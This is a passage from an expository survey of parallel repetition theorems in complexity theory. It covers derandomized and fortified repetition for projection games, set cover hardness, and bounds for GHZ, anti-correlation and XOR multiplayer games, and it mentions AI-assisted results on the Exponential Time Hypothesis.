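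Moshkovitz and Raz removed part of this obstacle with a new PCP construction that has low value from the start. It gives projection games of value δ and nearly linear size, but the number of answers can be as large as exp(1/δ^c) for some constant c. If c = 1, for example, a game of value 1/ln n has about n answers, which is acceptable, but a game of value 1/(ln n)⁵ would have exp((ln n)⁵) answers, which is more than any polynomial in n.

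Dinur and Steurer repeated the first kind of game instead. Their bound for games of small value v is (4v)^(k/4) after k repetitions, so 24 copies of a game of value 1/ln n have value at most (4/ln n)⁶. For large n this is below 1/(ln n)⁵, while the number of answers grows only to n²⁴. Earlier repetition theorems were too weak at such small values. They conclude that, for any constant c, it is NP-hard to distinguish games of value 1 from games of value at most 1/(log n)^c, even when the number of answers is at most the size of the game.

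Moshkovitz had shown that approximating set cover within (1 − ε)·ln n is NP-hard for every ε > 0, assuming an unproved conjecture about projection games. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021) describes Dinur and Steurer's theorem as a weaker version of that conjecture that is still strong enough for set cover, so the hardness result no longer depends on the conjecture.

Because the new reduction has polynomial size, it can also rule out some algorithms that take more than polynomial time. Dinur and Steurer's reduction takes time n^(O(1/ε)), and slower algorithms with approximation ratios below ln n were already known. Together, these results show that approximating set cover within (1 − ε)·ln n takes time 2^(n^Θ(ε)), assuming that some problems in NP cannot be solved in time 2^(n^o(1)).

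## Repetition with fewer questions

If a game has N equally likely question pairs, the verifier needs k·log₂ N random bits for k independent copies, and the repeated game has N^k question pairs. In derandomized parallel repetition, the verifier draws all k pairs together from a much smaller set of permitted lists. For example, the clause–variable game for a formula of 1,000 clauses has 3,000 question pairs, and twenty independent copies have about 3·10⁶⁹. If the verifier used only one extra random bit per copy, the repeated game would have about three billion. The question is whether the provers' chance of winning can still fall exponentially in k when the verifier uses only log₂ N + O(k) random bits. Such a game has almost linear size, N^(1+o(1)), as long as k is much smaller than log N.

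### What a smaller game is worth

The size of the repeated game matters because a hardness proof transfers a running time as well as a gap. If a formula of size n becomes a repeated game of size M = n^k, a running time of 2^n on the formula corresponds to 2^(M^(1/k)) on the game. If repetition made the size grow almost linearly, the exponent would stay close to M.

Complexity theorists usually based such time bounds on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm decides in time 2^(cn) whether a formula with n variables and three-variable clauses is satisfiable. The hypothesis is almost certainly false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a faster algorithm found by one of its models, and Anthropic released a similar result within hours. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního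 času* reported that a computer check in Lean covers a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to organise a review but warned that their involvement was not a certification. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a separate, elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Some authors remain cautious. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), for example, says that the AI companies' preprints "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

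The new algorithms take time 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))), so the exponent is only slightly smaller than n. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, therefore return to an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt. It states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides all formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), and the new algorithms are consistent with it. Under this hypothesis, a reduction from size n to size n^b rules out time 2^(M^(1/b−ε)) for target instances of size M. Three independent copies of a game of nearly linear size then give a bound of 2^(M^(1/3−ε)), and an almost linear repetition would give 2^(M^(1−ε)). The failure of ETH therefore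 weakens the exponent by an arbitrarily small amount, and derandomized repetition would be nearly as useful as before. The time bound for set cover rests on an even weaker assumption, which the new algorithms do not affect.

### Guessing one question to learn the rest

In 1995 Feige and Kilian proved that for many games no such saving is possible. Their result concerns soft games of small degree. A game has degree at most d if each question can accompany at most d questions to the other prover. It is s-soft if, for any s question pairs, the provers have a strategy that wins on all of them, so every contradiction in the game involves more than s question pairs.

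Suppose the verifier chooses among N^(1+ε) lists, and every question pair appears equally often in copy 1. Each pair is then the first entry in N^ε of the lists. The provers can win as follows.

1. Alice guesses Bob's first question from the at most d questions that can accompany hers. Bob guesses Alice's in the same way. Both are right with probability at least 1/d².
2. If they are right, both know the first question pair, and so both know the N^ε lists the verifier could have chosen.
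3. These lists contain at most k·N^ε question pairs between them. If the game is soft enough, some strategy wins on all of these, and the provers have agreed on one in advance for every possible first pair.

In a clause–variable game where each variable appears in five clauses, Alice guesses correctly with probability 1/5 and Bob with probability 1/3. They win all the copies with probability at least 1/15, regardless of how many copies there are.

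The full theorem lets the verifier use c·log₂ N random bits for any constant c. Moshkovitz, Ramnarayan and Yuen (2016), in *A No-Go Theorem for Derandomized Parallel Repetition*, restate it: if G is N^ε-soft and has degree d, the repeated game has value at least

(2d)^(−4c²/ε²).

For d = 5, c = 2 and ε = 1/2 this is only 10⁻⁶⁴, but it is the same for every k. To reach a small value δ, the verifier has to start from a game whose degree is at least some power of 1/δ.

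Softness is hard to avoid. In a game that isn't soft, an algorithm can look for a small contradictory set by trying every set of N^ε question pairs, in time about 2^(N^ε·log N). If satisfiability takes longer than that, some of the hard games must be soft. This argument assumes only the Satisfiability Hypothesis, so the barrier would remain even if ETH were false.

### Games and verifiers that defeat the guess

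The barrier relies on the game having low degree, which lets a prover guess the other's question. In a free game any question can accompany any other, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. Ronen Shaltiel proved a derandomized repetition theorem for free games, in which long answers add less to the number of random bits than they do with independent copies. The saving is modest, because reaching value δ still raises the size of the game to a power of order log(1/δ). Turning an ordinary game into a free one also makes it much larger.

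Irit Dinur and Or Meir used games whose question pairs form a linear space, so the verifier can ask about a whole random subspace at once. If each question pair is a string of 20 bits, ten random strings generate a subspace of up to 1,024 pairs. The verifier needs 200 random bits to choose it, compared with 20,480 for 1,024 independent pairs. A theorem of Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson shows that the value falls, but only polynomially in the number of copies. Converting a general game to this form also weakens its gap, so the method has given no new hardness results.

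Another option is to change the verifier before repeating the game. Feige and Kilian, in a later paper, and Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson used a verifier that flips a coin to choose between two kinds of round, which Moshkovitz calls "compare" and "confuse" in *Parallel Repetition From Fortification*. In a compare round the players play Dinur and Steurer's game for two Bobs, whose answers must require the same answer from Alice. In a confuse round the verifier sends them unrelated questions and checks nothing. The players can't tell the rounds apart, so neither can narrow the other's question down to a few candidates. The confuse rounds also force them to be consistent across the whole game, not just on neighbouring questions. With independent copies, Feige and Kilian's bound on the value falls polynomially in k, and Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson's falls exponentially in √k. Both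 fall more slowly than Raz's bound, but their proofs are combinatorial.

### Fortified games

Moshkovitz's own change to the game, called fortification, makes the value of independent copies nearly the product of their individual values. Feige's game illustrates what fortification has to prevent. If Alice knew that Bob's bit was 0, both could name Bob, answer 0 and always win. The part of the game with all of Alice's questions and half of Bob's therefore has value 1. In two copies, the coordinated provers win copy 1 exactly when x₁ = y₂. If they win it, Alice knows Bob's bit in copy 2, and so which such part of that copy they are in.

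For a set S of one prover's questions and a set T of the other's, the rectangle S × T is the game in which the verifier draws its question pair from the original distribution, conditioned on one question being in S and the other in T. A game G is (δ, ε)-fortified if every rectangle whose two sides each contain at least a fraction δ of the questions has value at most val(G) + ε. Requiring this bound for every large set of question pairs would be too strong, because the game restricted to the pairs on which the best strategy wins always has value 1.

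Moshkovitz works with the two-Bob version of a projection game, where every round is a compare round. Let v be its value and L the number of answers Alice could have given in the original game. If the two-Bob game is (δ, ε)-fortified and 2δ·L^(k−1) ≤ ε, then k independent copies have value at most

(v + ε)^k + kε.

The proof handles one copy at a time.

1. Fix the questions in the first k − 1 copies. Each player's answers now depend only on their question in copy k.
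2. The players win the first k − 1 copies if their answers require the same list of answers from Alice. There are L^(k−1) such lists. For each one, the first player's questions that lead to it form a set S and the second player's form a set T. The wins in the first k − 1 copies therefore divide into at most L^(k−1) rectangles in copy k.
3. In a rectangle with both sides at least δ, the players win copy k with probability at most v + ε.
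4. The rectangles with a smaller side have total probability at most 2δ·L^(k−1), which is at most ε.

So the chance of winning k copies is at most (v + ε) times the chance of winning k − 1, plus ε. Applying this inequality k times gives the bound. The players never have to agree on a shared record R, and showing that they can takes up most of the general proof.

For ten copies with v = 0.9, L = 2 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.363, close to the 0.349 the players would reach by playing each copy separately. For a projection game of value 0.9 that has not been fortified, Dinur and Steurer's formula gives 0.993 at ten copies. The condition on δ requires the game to be fortified against rectangles whose sides contain only about a millionth of the questions.

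### Hiding the real question in a bundle

To fortify a game, the verifier draws a question x for each player as before but sends a bundle of D questions that includes x. The player answers all D, and the verifier checks only the answer to x. This doesn't change the game's value. Players with a good strategy for single questions can use it on every question in the bundle. Conversely, players with a good strategy for bundles can win the original game equally often if each picks a random bundle that contains their question.

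Bundling helps because restricting the bundles hardly restricts the real question. Suppose half of all questions are easy and each bundle holds 1,000 random questions. At most two bundles in a billion contain more than 60% easy questions, so even in a set of only a millionth of the bundles, almost all contain 60% or fewer.

Completely random bundles would require too much randomness, so Moshkovitz took them from an extractor, a fixed collection of bundles with the following property. If the verifier picks a random bundle from any δ fraction of the collection, and then a random question from that bundle, the question is within statistical distance ε of uniform. In her first proof, she assumed that if each player's question is nearly uniform, the pair of questions must also have nearly the right distribution. Bhangale, Saptharishi and colleagues gave a counterexample in *On Fortification of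 Projection Games* (2015).

The assumption fails because the verifier asks only a small fraction of the possible question pairs. Take ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, and suppose a millionth of the questions form an easy patch and are paired only with each other. The patch barely affects the value of the whole game. Now suppose each player's set of bundles makes every question in the patch 10,000 times likelier than usual. Only 1% of each player's questions then come from the patch, which the extractor property allows. But a pair inside the patch becomes 10,000 · 10,000 times likelier relative to an ordinary pair. Such pairs are normally a millionth of all pairs, so in the rectangle these easy pairs outweigh the rest by about 100 to 1.

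Bhangale and colleagues replace the extractor with what they call a fortifier, which also limits the sum of the squared deviations from uniform. Squaring gives extra weight to a large excess on a few questions, and in the example the sum is about 10,000 times the limit. Expander graphs that mix fast enough are fortifiers. Moshkovitz independently repaired her proof with a stronger extractor.

With expanders, the bundle size D grows from order log(1/δ)/ε² in the first version to order 1/(ε²δ). Bhangale and colleagues show that if D is much below 1/(εδ), no collection of bundles works for every game. Ignoring constant factors, the ten-copy example above now needs bundles of about a trillion questions instead of about 20 million. If a single question has seven possible answers, a bundle has 7^D possible answers.

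For a fixed target value, D is a constant, so fortification still gives a combinatorial proof that projection games of arbitrarily small constant value are hard to distinguish from games of value 1. It no longer gives the hardness of set cover, which needs a value below about 1/(log n)⁴. The fraction δ must be smaller than this value, so D exceeds (log n)⁴ and the number of possible answers grows faster than any polynomial in n.

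The method depends on the projection property. In the condition 2δ·L^(k−1) ≤ ε, L is the number of possible answers for Alice, and only Bob's questions come in bundles. In a general game, L would have to be the number of possible answers to a bundle. That number is exponential in 1/δ, so making δ smaller makes the condition harder to meet.

### Why fortified games resist derandomizing

A fortified game needs fewer independent copies, but k copies still have N^k question pairs. The proof fails if the copies are correlated, because it fixes the questions in the earlier copies. If the verifier has few random bits, this can leave the question in copy k far from uniform.

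The 2016 no-go theorem of Moshkovitz and colleagues turns this into a general obstacle, without assuming small degree. It rules out a method of proof, but it can't rule out derandomized repetition altogether, because some games of large degree contain a hidden game of very low value. Repeating such a game with few random bits can uncover the hidden game, and the value then drops for reasons that have little to do with repetition.

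The proofs of Raz's theorem and most of its successors use this method. They show that when the provers win some copies, a real question pair can still be inserted into another copy. A robust embedding is a version of this method that consists of two rules. One turns Alice's real question into a full list and the other does the same for Bob's, with both real questions in the same position i. For nearly every real question pair, the provers must win the chosen copies on the resulting pair of lists.

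The theorem assumes uniform marginals, meaning that in each copy taken alone, every question pair is as likely as in the base game. All existing repetition schemes satisfy this. Let Φ be the number of question pairs in the repeated game divided by N. Each base pair then appears in copy s in exactly Φ of the lists.

1. Let the provers use their best single-copy strategy in copy s. They win it with probability val(G), which is large enough for the embedding to apply.
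2. The N real question pairs lead to N different pairs of lists, since they differ in position i. In nearly all of these the provers win copy s.
3. Each base pair can appear in copy s at most Φ times, so about N/Φ different base pairs must appear there.
4. Alice's question in copy s depends only on her real question, and Bob's only on his. The pairs in copy s therefore come from a rectangle, and the provers' single-copy strategy wins on nearly all of it.

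If Φ is small, this rectangle is large, which is impossible in a fortified game. If the copies are independent, Φ is N^(k−1), so the rectangle can be tiny and there is no contradiction. Much of the proof handles embeddings that succeed only approximately. The proof works for any Φ up to about N^0.49, provided the game is fortified against rectangles of relative size about 1/(Φ·log² Φ).

The theorem applies to any scheme that accepts even one suitably fortified game, and random games are usually fortified. The proofs by Shaltiel and by Dinur and Meir both use robust embeddings, so neither can reach almost linear size without a new idea. A proof could still exploit some weakness that fortified games lack, though nobody has found a way to do so. Moshkovitz and Raz's PCP construction avoids embeddings, and it has nearly linear size and very long answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues leave open whether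 a similar barrier applies to schemes of larger polynomial size whose value falls exponentially.

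## Games with three or more players

The theorems so far concern two provers, but many checks involve more. For example, a constraint on three variables gives a game in which three players each supply one value, as in Håstad's three-bit test. The definitions carry over, with one question for each player. The parallel repetition conjecture is that repetition makes the value fall exponentially for every game of value below 1. Raz proved this for two players, but it is still open for three or more.

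### Three bits with an even sum

The standard test case is the GHZ game, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. The verifier draws three bits x, y and z at random from the four triples with an even sum: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each player receives one bit and answers with one bit. The sum of the answers must be even if the questions are 000 and odd otherwise. To win on all four triples, the players need

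a₀ + b₀ + c₀ = 0, a₀ + b₁ + c₁ = 1, a₁ + b₀ + c₁ = 1, a₁ + b₁ + c₀ = 1 (modulo 2).

Each answer appears twice on the left, so the left-hand sides sum to 0. The right-hand sides sum to 1, which means at least one equation fails. Players who always answer 1 satisfy the last three equations, so the value is 3/4.

In the two-player proof, the players agree on a record R that reveals one question from each pair, which makes their hidden questions independent. No record does this for GHZ questions. If R reveals only x in some copy, y and z must still add up to x modulo 2, and players 2 and 3 cannot sample such bits separately. If R reveals two of the questions, it also reveals the third.

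Revealing everything causes a different problem. Suppose the players win the copies in S only when the sum of player 1's questions over all n copies is even. In a winning run, player 1's questions in the other copies then determine player 1's question in the real copy. Players 2 and 3 don't know that question, so they can't draw R with the right probabilities. This problem doesn't arise with two players, because R hides about half of Alice's questions and so reveals almost nothing about the sum.

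### Changing one question at a time

*Multiplayer parallel repetition for expanding games* (Dinur, Harsha and colleagues, 2016) shows that Raz's method still works for connected games. In the graph that defines connectedness, each point is a possible list of questions, one per player, and an edge joins two points if they differ in only one player's question. The game is connected if one can walk from any point to any other. Free games are connected, because we can change the questions one player at a time. The GHZ game is not connected. No two of its four question triples differ in exactly one bit, so all four points are isolated.

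In a connected game, R can reveal every question but one in each copy. For most copies, R then has nearly the same distribution for any two joined points. By following the joins from point to point, we find that R hardly depends on the real questions at all. The players can therefore read it from shared random bits and don't need Holenstein's darts. If the value of the game is at most 1 − ε, then for large enough n

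val(Gⁿ) ≤ e^(−cε⁵λ²n/log|A|),

where c is a universal constant, |A| is the number of possible answer lists, and λ is the spectral gap of the graph of joined points. The gap can be tiny when the game has many questions, so the rate can depend on the size of the game, which does not happen in Raz's theorem. The method covers every two-player game too, because such a game splits into connected parts and each player can tell from their own question which part they are in.

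A verifier who is free to change the game can make it better connected before repeating it, as Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen do with a technique called anchoring. *Parallel Repetition of k-Player Projection Games* (2023) proves exponential decay for projection games by comparing each one with a related connected game. Neither result helps with the GHZ game itself. Its questions are tightly linked, and Dinur and colleagues considered it the "hardest instance" of the problem.

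### Three players, two answers

In the anti-correlation game, the verifier picks two of the three players at random, sends them 1, and sends the third player 0. The two who received 1 must answer with different bits, and the third player's answer doesn't matter. Each player only has to decide which bit to give in reply to 1. With three players and two bits, at least two players make the same choice, and in the best strategy exactly two do. The verifier picks those two with probability 1/3, so the value is 2/3.

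Feige's *Test Your Telepathic Skills* presents the game as a puzzle about three children who claim to be telepathic. Their father proposes testing them on three copies at once and argues that, without telepathy, they would win all three with probability at most (2/3)³, which is below 0.3. They win all three in 65 out of 100 trials.

They could do it with a simple strategy. A player who receives 1 in all three copies answers 0 in all of them. Any other player answers 1 in every copy where they received 1. The outcome depends only on which player sits out each copy, which gives 27 equally likely cases.

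| Who sits out | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One player sits out two copies, another sits out one, the third sits out none | 18 | Win all three |
| Each player sits out one copy | 6 | Lose all three |
| One player sits out all three copies | 3 | Lose all three |

In the first row, the player who takes part in every copy always answers 0, and their partner always answers 1. The players therefore win all three copies with probability 18/27 = 2/3, the same as for one copy. As in Feige's two-player game, whenever they lose one copy, they lose every copy.

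By playing the copies in groups of three, the players can win all n copies with probability at least (2/3)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of 3. For 21 copies that is about 5.9%, compared with 0.02% for independent play. Girish, Holmgren and colleagues (2022) proved in *Parallel Repetition For All 3-Player Games Over Binary Alphabet* that the value still falls exponentially. They show that if the players won too often, they could win almost all of some large set of copies by each giving a fixed answer in each copy, whatever the questions. This is impossible, because players with fixed answers win or lose each copy independently. The decay holds only for ordinary players, and the game's no-signalling value does not fall at all.

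### Lines in a winning set

The only bound for all games comes from an argument Verbitsky published in 1996. Suppose the game has q equally likely question lists, numbered 1 to q. The questions in n copies then form a string of n symbols, and any strategy wins on some set W of these strings.

A combinatorial line is a set of q strings made from a template such as 1∗2∗, which must contain at least one star. The first string has 1 in place of every star, the second has 2, and so on up to q. If W contained a whole line, the players could win a single copy every time.

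1. They agree on the template in advance.
2. Each player writes their real question in every starred copy. In the other copies they write their own question from the list that the template fixes there.
3. Each player applies the strategy for n copies and returns the answer for one particular starred copy, the same for everyone.

Whichever list r the verifier draws, the players' questions together form the template with r in place of each star. That string is in W, so the players win. But no strategy always wins a game of value below 1, so W cannot contain a line.

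In the anti-correlation game, for example, the winning set contains no complete line. Each question list is numbered by the player who sits out. The players lose on strings with three equal symbols, such as 111, and on strings with three different symbols, such as 123. Every line contains one of these losing strings. A template with two or three stars always produces a string of equal symbols. A template with one star does too if its two fixed symbols are equal, as when 11∗ produces 111. If they differ, it produces a string of three different symbols, as when 12∗ produces 123.

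The density Hales–Jewett theorem states that for every δ > 0 and every q, once n is large enough, any set containing at least a fraction δ of the qⁿ strings contains a line. The value of Gⁿ therefore tends to 0. This argument does not depend on the number of players or the length of their answers. If some question lists are more likely than others, it still works on a constant fraction of the copies. Furstenberg and Katznelson proved the theorem in 1991, and *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009), written by a group of mathematicians working together online, gave a different proof.

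Bhangale and colleagues describe the resulting bound as roughly 1/log^(∗q) n. The function log∗ n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to bring it down to a constant, and each further star gives the number of times one must apply the previous function to do the same. A tower of five 2s, each the exponent of the one below, is already 2^65536, and even 1/log∗ n reaches 1/10 only when n is about a tower of ten.

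### What unlimited answers make equivalent

The argument also works for patterns more general than lines. The players need q strings that run through all q question lists in some copy i, where each player's question in copy i determines that player's questions in every other copy. Researchers call such a pattern a forbidden subgraph. The value of Gⁿ is at most the largest possible fraction of strings in a set with no forbidden subgraph.

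Mittal proved in 2025 that no better bound is possible if the answers can be long enough. For almost any set of questions and any n, there is a game whose n-fold value is exactly this fraction. Each player answers with a position and a list of questions, as in the long-answer game described earlier, but the set W of accepted lists is a largest set with no forbidden subgraph instead of a random set.

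As before, the players can win all n copies whenever their questions form a string in W. To always win a single copy, the players would all have to use the same position, and their lists for all possible questions would together form a forbidden subgraph inside W. The value of one copy is therefore below 1.

Hązła, Holenstein and Rao showed in *Forbidden Subgraph Bounds for Parallel Repetition and the Density Hales-Jewett Theorem* (2016) that the forbidden subgraphs for the question set of the anti-correlation game, and for its versions with more players, are exactly the combinatorial lines. A repetition bound for these questions that did not depend on the answer length would therefore also be a bound for the density Hales–Jewett theorem.

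For GHZ questions the patterns are squares. Let x, y and d be strings of n bits, with d not all zeros and addition modulo 2 in each place. The corners of a square are

(x, y), (x + d, y), (x, y + d), (x + d, y + d).

Each corner of a square gives the first two players' lists, and the third player's list is their sum. At each corner, a player's list is either the original or the original shifted by d. The third list is shifted at the two corners where exactly one of the first two is. With 0 for "not shifted" and 1 for "shifted", the four corners are 000, 101, 011 and 110, the four GHZ triples. Players who won on all four corners could therefore win a single copy every time. The best known bound on sets without squares comes from the Hales–Jewett theorem, so a better repetition bound for GHZ questions with unlimited answers would also be progress on a hard open problem in combinatorics.

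The faster rates that follow avoid this barrier because they concern one game with a fixed, finite set of answers. The rate, or the number of copies at which the bound takes effect, may depend on the game.

### Weaker kinds of connection

Girish and colleagues define a looser kind of connection by looking at each player separately. Two of a player's questions are joined if both can occur while everyone else's questions stay the same. A game is playerwise connected if every player's questions form a connected graph. For example, a game with question triples 000, 100, 010, 001 and 111 is not connected, because 111 is isolated from the other four. But it is playerwise connected, because each player can receive 0 or 1 while the other two receive 0. The value of n copies of a playerwise connected game decays polynomially, to at most n^(−c), where c > 0 depends on the game.

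They also sorted all three-player games with binary questions into five classes:

- games that are really two-player games
- playerwise connected games
- games with GHZ questions
- games with anti-correlation questions
- games in which the third question is the product of the first two

Girish, Holmgren, Mittal, Raz and Zhan (2022) studied three-player games with binary questions and value below 1. They proved that the value decays at least polynomially under parallel repetition, but for anti-correlation questions, where exactly one player receives a 1, their proof also required binary answers. *Polynomial Bounds On Parallel Repetition For All 3-Player Games With Binary Inputs* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement.

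The proof reduces the missing class to one family of games. Alice and Bob each write down k bits, Charlie names a position, and the verifier again picks two players at random. If it picks Alice and Bob, then in each position at least one of them must have written 1. If it picks Charlie and one of the others, Charlie must have named a position where that player wrote 0. The simplest plan is for Alice and Bob to write 0 only in separate, fixed positions. But Charlie isn't told which of them he is playing with, so he can't be sure of naming the right position. Most of the proof shows that players who win many copies must be following something close to this plan.

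A third kind of connection is defined for pairs of players. A game is pairwise connected if, for every two players, the graph joining the questions they can receive together is connected. This fails, for example, if players 1 and 2 share a coin flip that player 3 can't see. In a two-player game, a shared coin flip splits the game into two separate games, but here player 3 doesn't know which one is being played. The GHZ game is pairwise connected because any two of its three question bits are independent.

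In November 2025 Bhangale and colleagues proved that for every three-player game of this kind with value below 1, the value of n copies is at most 1/(log log … log n) for large n, with a fixed number of logarithms. Their general theorem, for any number of players, concerns Abelian embeddings. An Abelian embedding assigns each question an element of a commutative group, such as the integers modulo 4, so that the elements for every possible question list sum to zero. It is trivial if each player's questions all get the same element. GHZ questions have a non-trivial embedding, since the bits themselves sum to zero modulo 2. Such embeddings obstruct the analytic method, but the theorem allows them as long as they disappear when one player is left out. (This has to hold for at least two choices of the player, and the game must be pairwise connected.)

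Formulas with d variables and m random clauses of three variables each show how these conditions compare. The verifier picks a clause, each player gives a value for one of its variables, and the players win if these values make the clause true. When m is much larger than d, the value of the game is close to 7/8. The next table shows how many clauses each condition requires, ignoring constant factors.

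| Type of game | Clauses needed | With 1,000 variables | Proven decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | d²·log d | 7 million | Exponential |
| Playerwise connected | d^1.5·√(log d) | 83,000 | Polynomial |
| Pairwise connected | d·log d | 7,000 | Repeated logarithm |

### Faster decay for GHZ questions

Holmgren and Raz proved polynomial decay for the GHZ game in 2020, and Braverman, Khot and Minzer improved this to exponential decay in 2023. The later proof relies on the verifier checking only the sum of the answers. For other rules on GHZ questions the best bound remained polynomial until February 2026, when Liu, Lovett and Mittal (2026), in *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness*, proved that for every game with GHZ questions and value below 1, once n is large enough,

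val(Gⁿ) ≤ e^(−n^c)

for a constant c > 0 that is the same for every such game. This falls faster than any power of n, but if c is below 1 it falls more slowly than true exponential decay. If c were 1/2, for example, the exponent would only double when n quadrupled.

As in Raz's proof, the aim is to find another copy that the players are still likely to lose after winning some. Squares provide such a copy because, if the questions come from the corners of a square, they are distributed like fresh GHZ questions in any copy where d has a 1, so the players win that copy with probability at most val(G). Liu and colleagues show that after some wins the distribution of the questions is close to a mixture of squares. They split each player's possible lists into pieces that behave like random sets, using a notion of randomness that Kelley and Meka introduced to study sets without three evenly spaced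 numbers.

They also prove a concentration bound. For every ε > 0, the probability that the players win more than a 3/4 + ε fraction of the GHZ copies is at most e^(−n^c), where c now depends on ε. A verifier who tolerates some losses can therefore use GHZ questions.

### When the verifier checks only a sum

In October 2026, Braverman and Minzer proved that the value of every k-player XOR game with value below 1 decays exponentially under parallel repetition, for any question distribution. In these games the answers are numbers modulo a prime p, and the verifier accepts if their sum equals a target that depends on the questions.

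Each copy gets a score of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. As in the calculation for two copies of CHSH, the chance of winning all n copies is the expected product of the scores in a set S of copies, averaged over all 2ⁿ sets S. If that expected product were at most (1 − δ)^|S| for every S, the chance of winning them all would be at most (1 − δ/2)ⁿ.

In the GHZ game this fails for every S. The product of the scores is +1 exactly when the players get the sum of the targets over S right, and they can do this with probability 3/4 however large S is. Each player counts the 1s among their own questions in S, giving counts u, v and w. Every copy with target 1 contains exactly two 1s, so the targets sum to (u + v + w)/2. Each player answers with half their count, rounded down, and player 1 adds 1. When two of the counts are odd, rounding lowers the total by exactly 1, and player 1's extra 1 corrects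 this. The players are wrong only when all three counts are even, which has probability 1/4. No single strategy can do this for all sets S at once, but a proof that bounds each S separately can't use this fact.

This trick is based on a perfect strategy that uses illegal answers. The rules allow only a half turn (the answer 1) or no turn (the answer 0), but suppose each player replies to question 1 with a quarter turn and to question 0 with no turn. The three replies then add up to a half turn exactly when the target is 1. Braverman and Minzer call this kind of strategy an Abelian embedding too, although here the embedding must also match the targets.

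The first step replaces G with a game in which each player has a twin. The verifier draws a question list as before, a random bit αᵢ for each original player, and a single random bit γ used for all the pairs. Player i receives xᵢ and αᵢ, and the twin receives xᵢ and αᵢ + γ. To win, the sum of all 2k answers must equal γ times the original target. Given a strategy g for G, each player and twin can answer g(xᵢ) multiplied by their extra bit. Each pair's answers then sum to γ·g(xᵢ), so they win whenever g wins in G. The same argument works for n copies, so any upper bound on the probability of winning n copies of the doubled game also applies to n copies of G.

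Quarter turns no longer work in the doubled game. When γ is 0, the twins receive identical questions and their turns must cancel, up to a constant. So when γ is 1, a pair's combined turn is some turn s if αᵢ = 0 and −s if αᵢ = 1. The target doesn't depend on αᵢ, so s and −s must be the same turn. Therefore s is either no turn or a half turn.

Excluding turns is not enough, because some games with no Abelian embedding still allow a large expected product for large sets S. Braverman and Minzer therefore exclude a wider class of strategies, which comes from quantum theory. In these strategies, each answer becomes a unitary operator, a generalised rotation of a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Operators of different players must commute, meaning that the order in which we apply them doesn't matter. In a perfect strategy, the players' operators together multiply one fixed non-zero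 vector by the right sign for every question list.

If the doubled game had such a strategy, the argument about twins would show that each operator describing the change of a twin's bit from 0 to 1 squares to the identity, at least on the part of the space that matters. The rules also let us write each player's operators in terms of the other players', so all the operators commute, even those of the same player. Commuting operators of this kind share an eigenvector, which each of them multiplies by +1 or −1. These signs are ordinary answers that would win G every time. So if G has value below 1, the doubled game has no perfect strategy of this kind.

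Such a game always has what Braverman and Minzer call an ordered contradiction. It is a sequence of question lists, each with a plus or minus sign, in which the signed sum of the targets is not zero. Each player's questions must also all disappear when we repeatedly delete neighbouring pairs of equal questions with opposite signs. The CHSH game has an ordered contradiction of length four.

| Sign | Alice's question | Bob's question | Target |
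|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| − | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| − | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Alice's questions cancel in two adjacent pairs. Bob's two 1s cancel first, and then his two 0s are adjacent and cancel too. The signed targets sum to 1. In the GHZ game, the order 000, 011, 101, 110 cancels player 1's questions, but player 2's questions are 0, 1, 0, 1, and none of them cancel. No other sequence works, because quarter turns satisfy all the equations.

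**Removing players with Cauchy–Schwarz.** The last step turns the ordered contradiction into a numerical bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Let C be the expected product of the scores in d copies of CHSH.

1. Draw two question pairs with the same x but independent y and y′. Alice gives the same answer in both, so her contribution cancels. C² is at most the expected product in a game with two Bobs, whose target is x(y + y′).
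2. Draw two rounds of that game with the same y and y′ but independent x and x′. Now both Bobs cancel, and C⁴ is at most the average of (−1) raised to the power (x + x′)(y + y′).

No players are left, so the copies are independent and their averages multiply. In one copy the exponent is odd a quarter of the time, so the average is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. For d copies, C⁴ is at most 2^(−d), so |C| is at most about 0.841^d. The chance of winning n copies is therefore at most about 0.92ⁿ, which is below 1/2 once n is at least 9. For a game with the same value and answer length, Holenstein's general bound falls below 1/2 only at about 530,000 copies.

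Other games need more rounds of this. In each round, Braverman and Minzer remove the players whose questions cancel in the most deeply nested way. They show that the ordered contradiction remains after each removal and becomes less nested, until no players are left and the target still varies. If this takes T rounds, the expected product is at most (1 − δ)^(d/2^T) for some δ > 0. In one of their examples, the verifier deals the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to three players in random order, and the sum of the answers must show whether the order is an even or an odd permutation. The contradiction has length six and takes five rounds, as the number of players goes from 3 to 4, 6, 8, 10 and finally 0, so the exponent is d/32. The proof gives a positive rate for every XOR game, but the rate can be very small.

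Braverman and Minzer say they used versions of ChatGPT to test earlier approaches. They also say that ChatGPT 6 helped them find the relevant quantum literature and proved a result that led them to the lemma about operators.

### Games still without a good bound

The XOR proof requires the verifier to check a sum, because only then can the probability of winning be written in terms of expected products. When a three-player game has a general rule and two players share information that the third lacks, Verbitsky's bound is often still the best available. Better bounds are known for pairwise connected games, but in general they fall only as the inverse of a repeated logarithm of the number of repetitions, much more slowly than the conjectured exponential decay.

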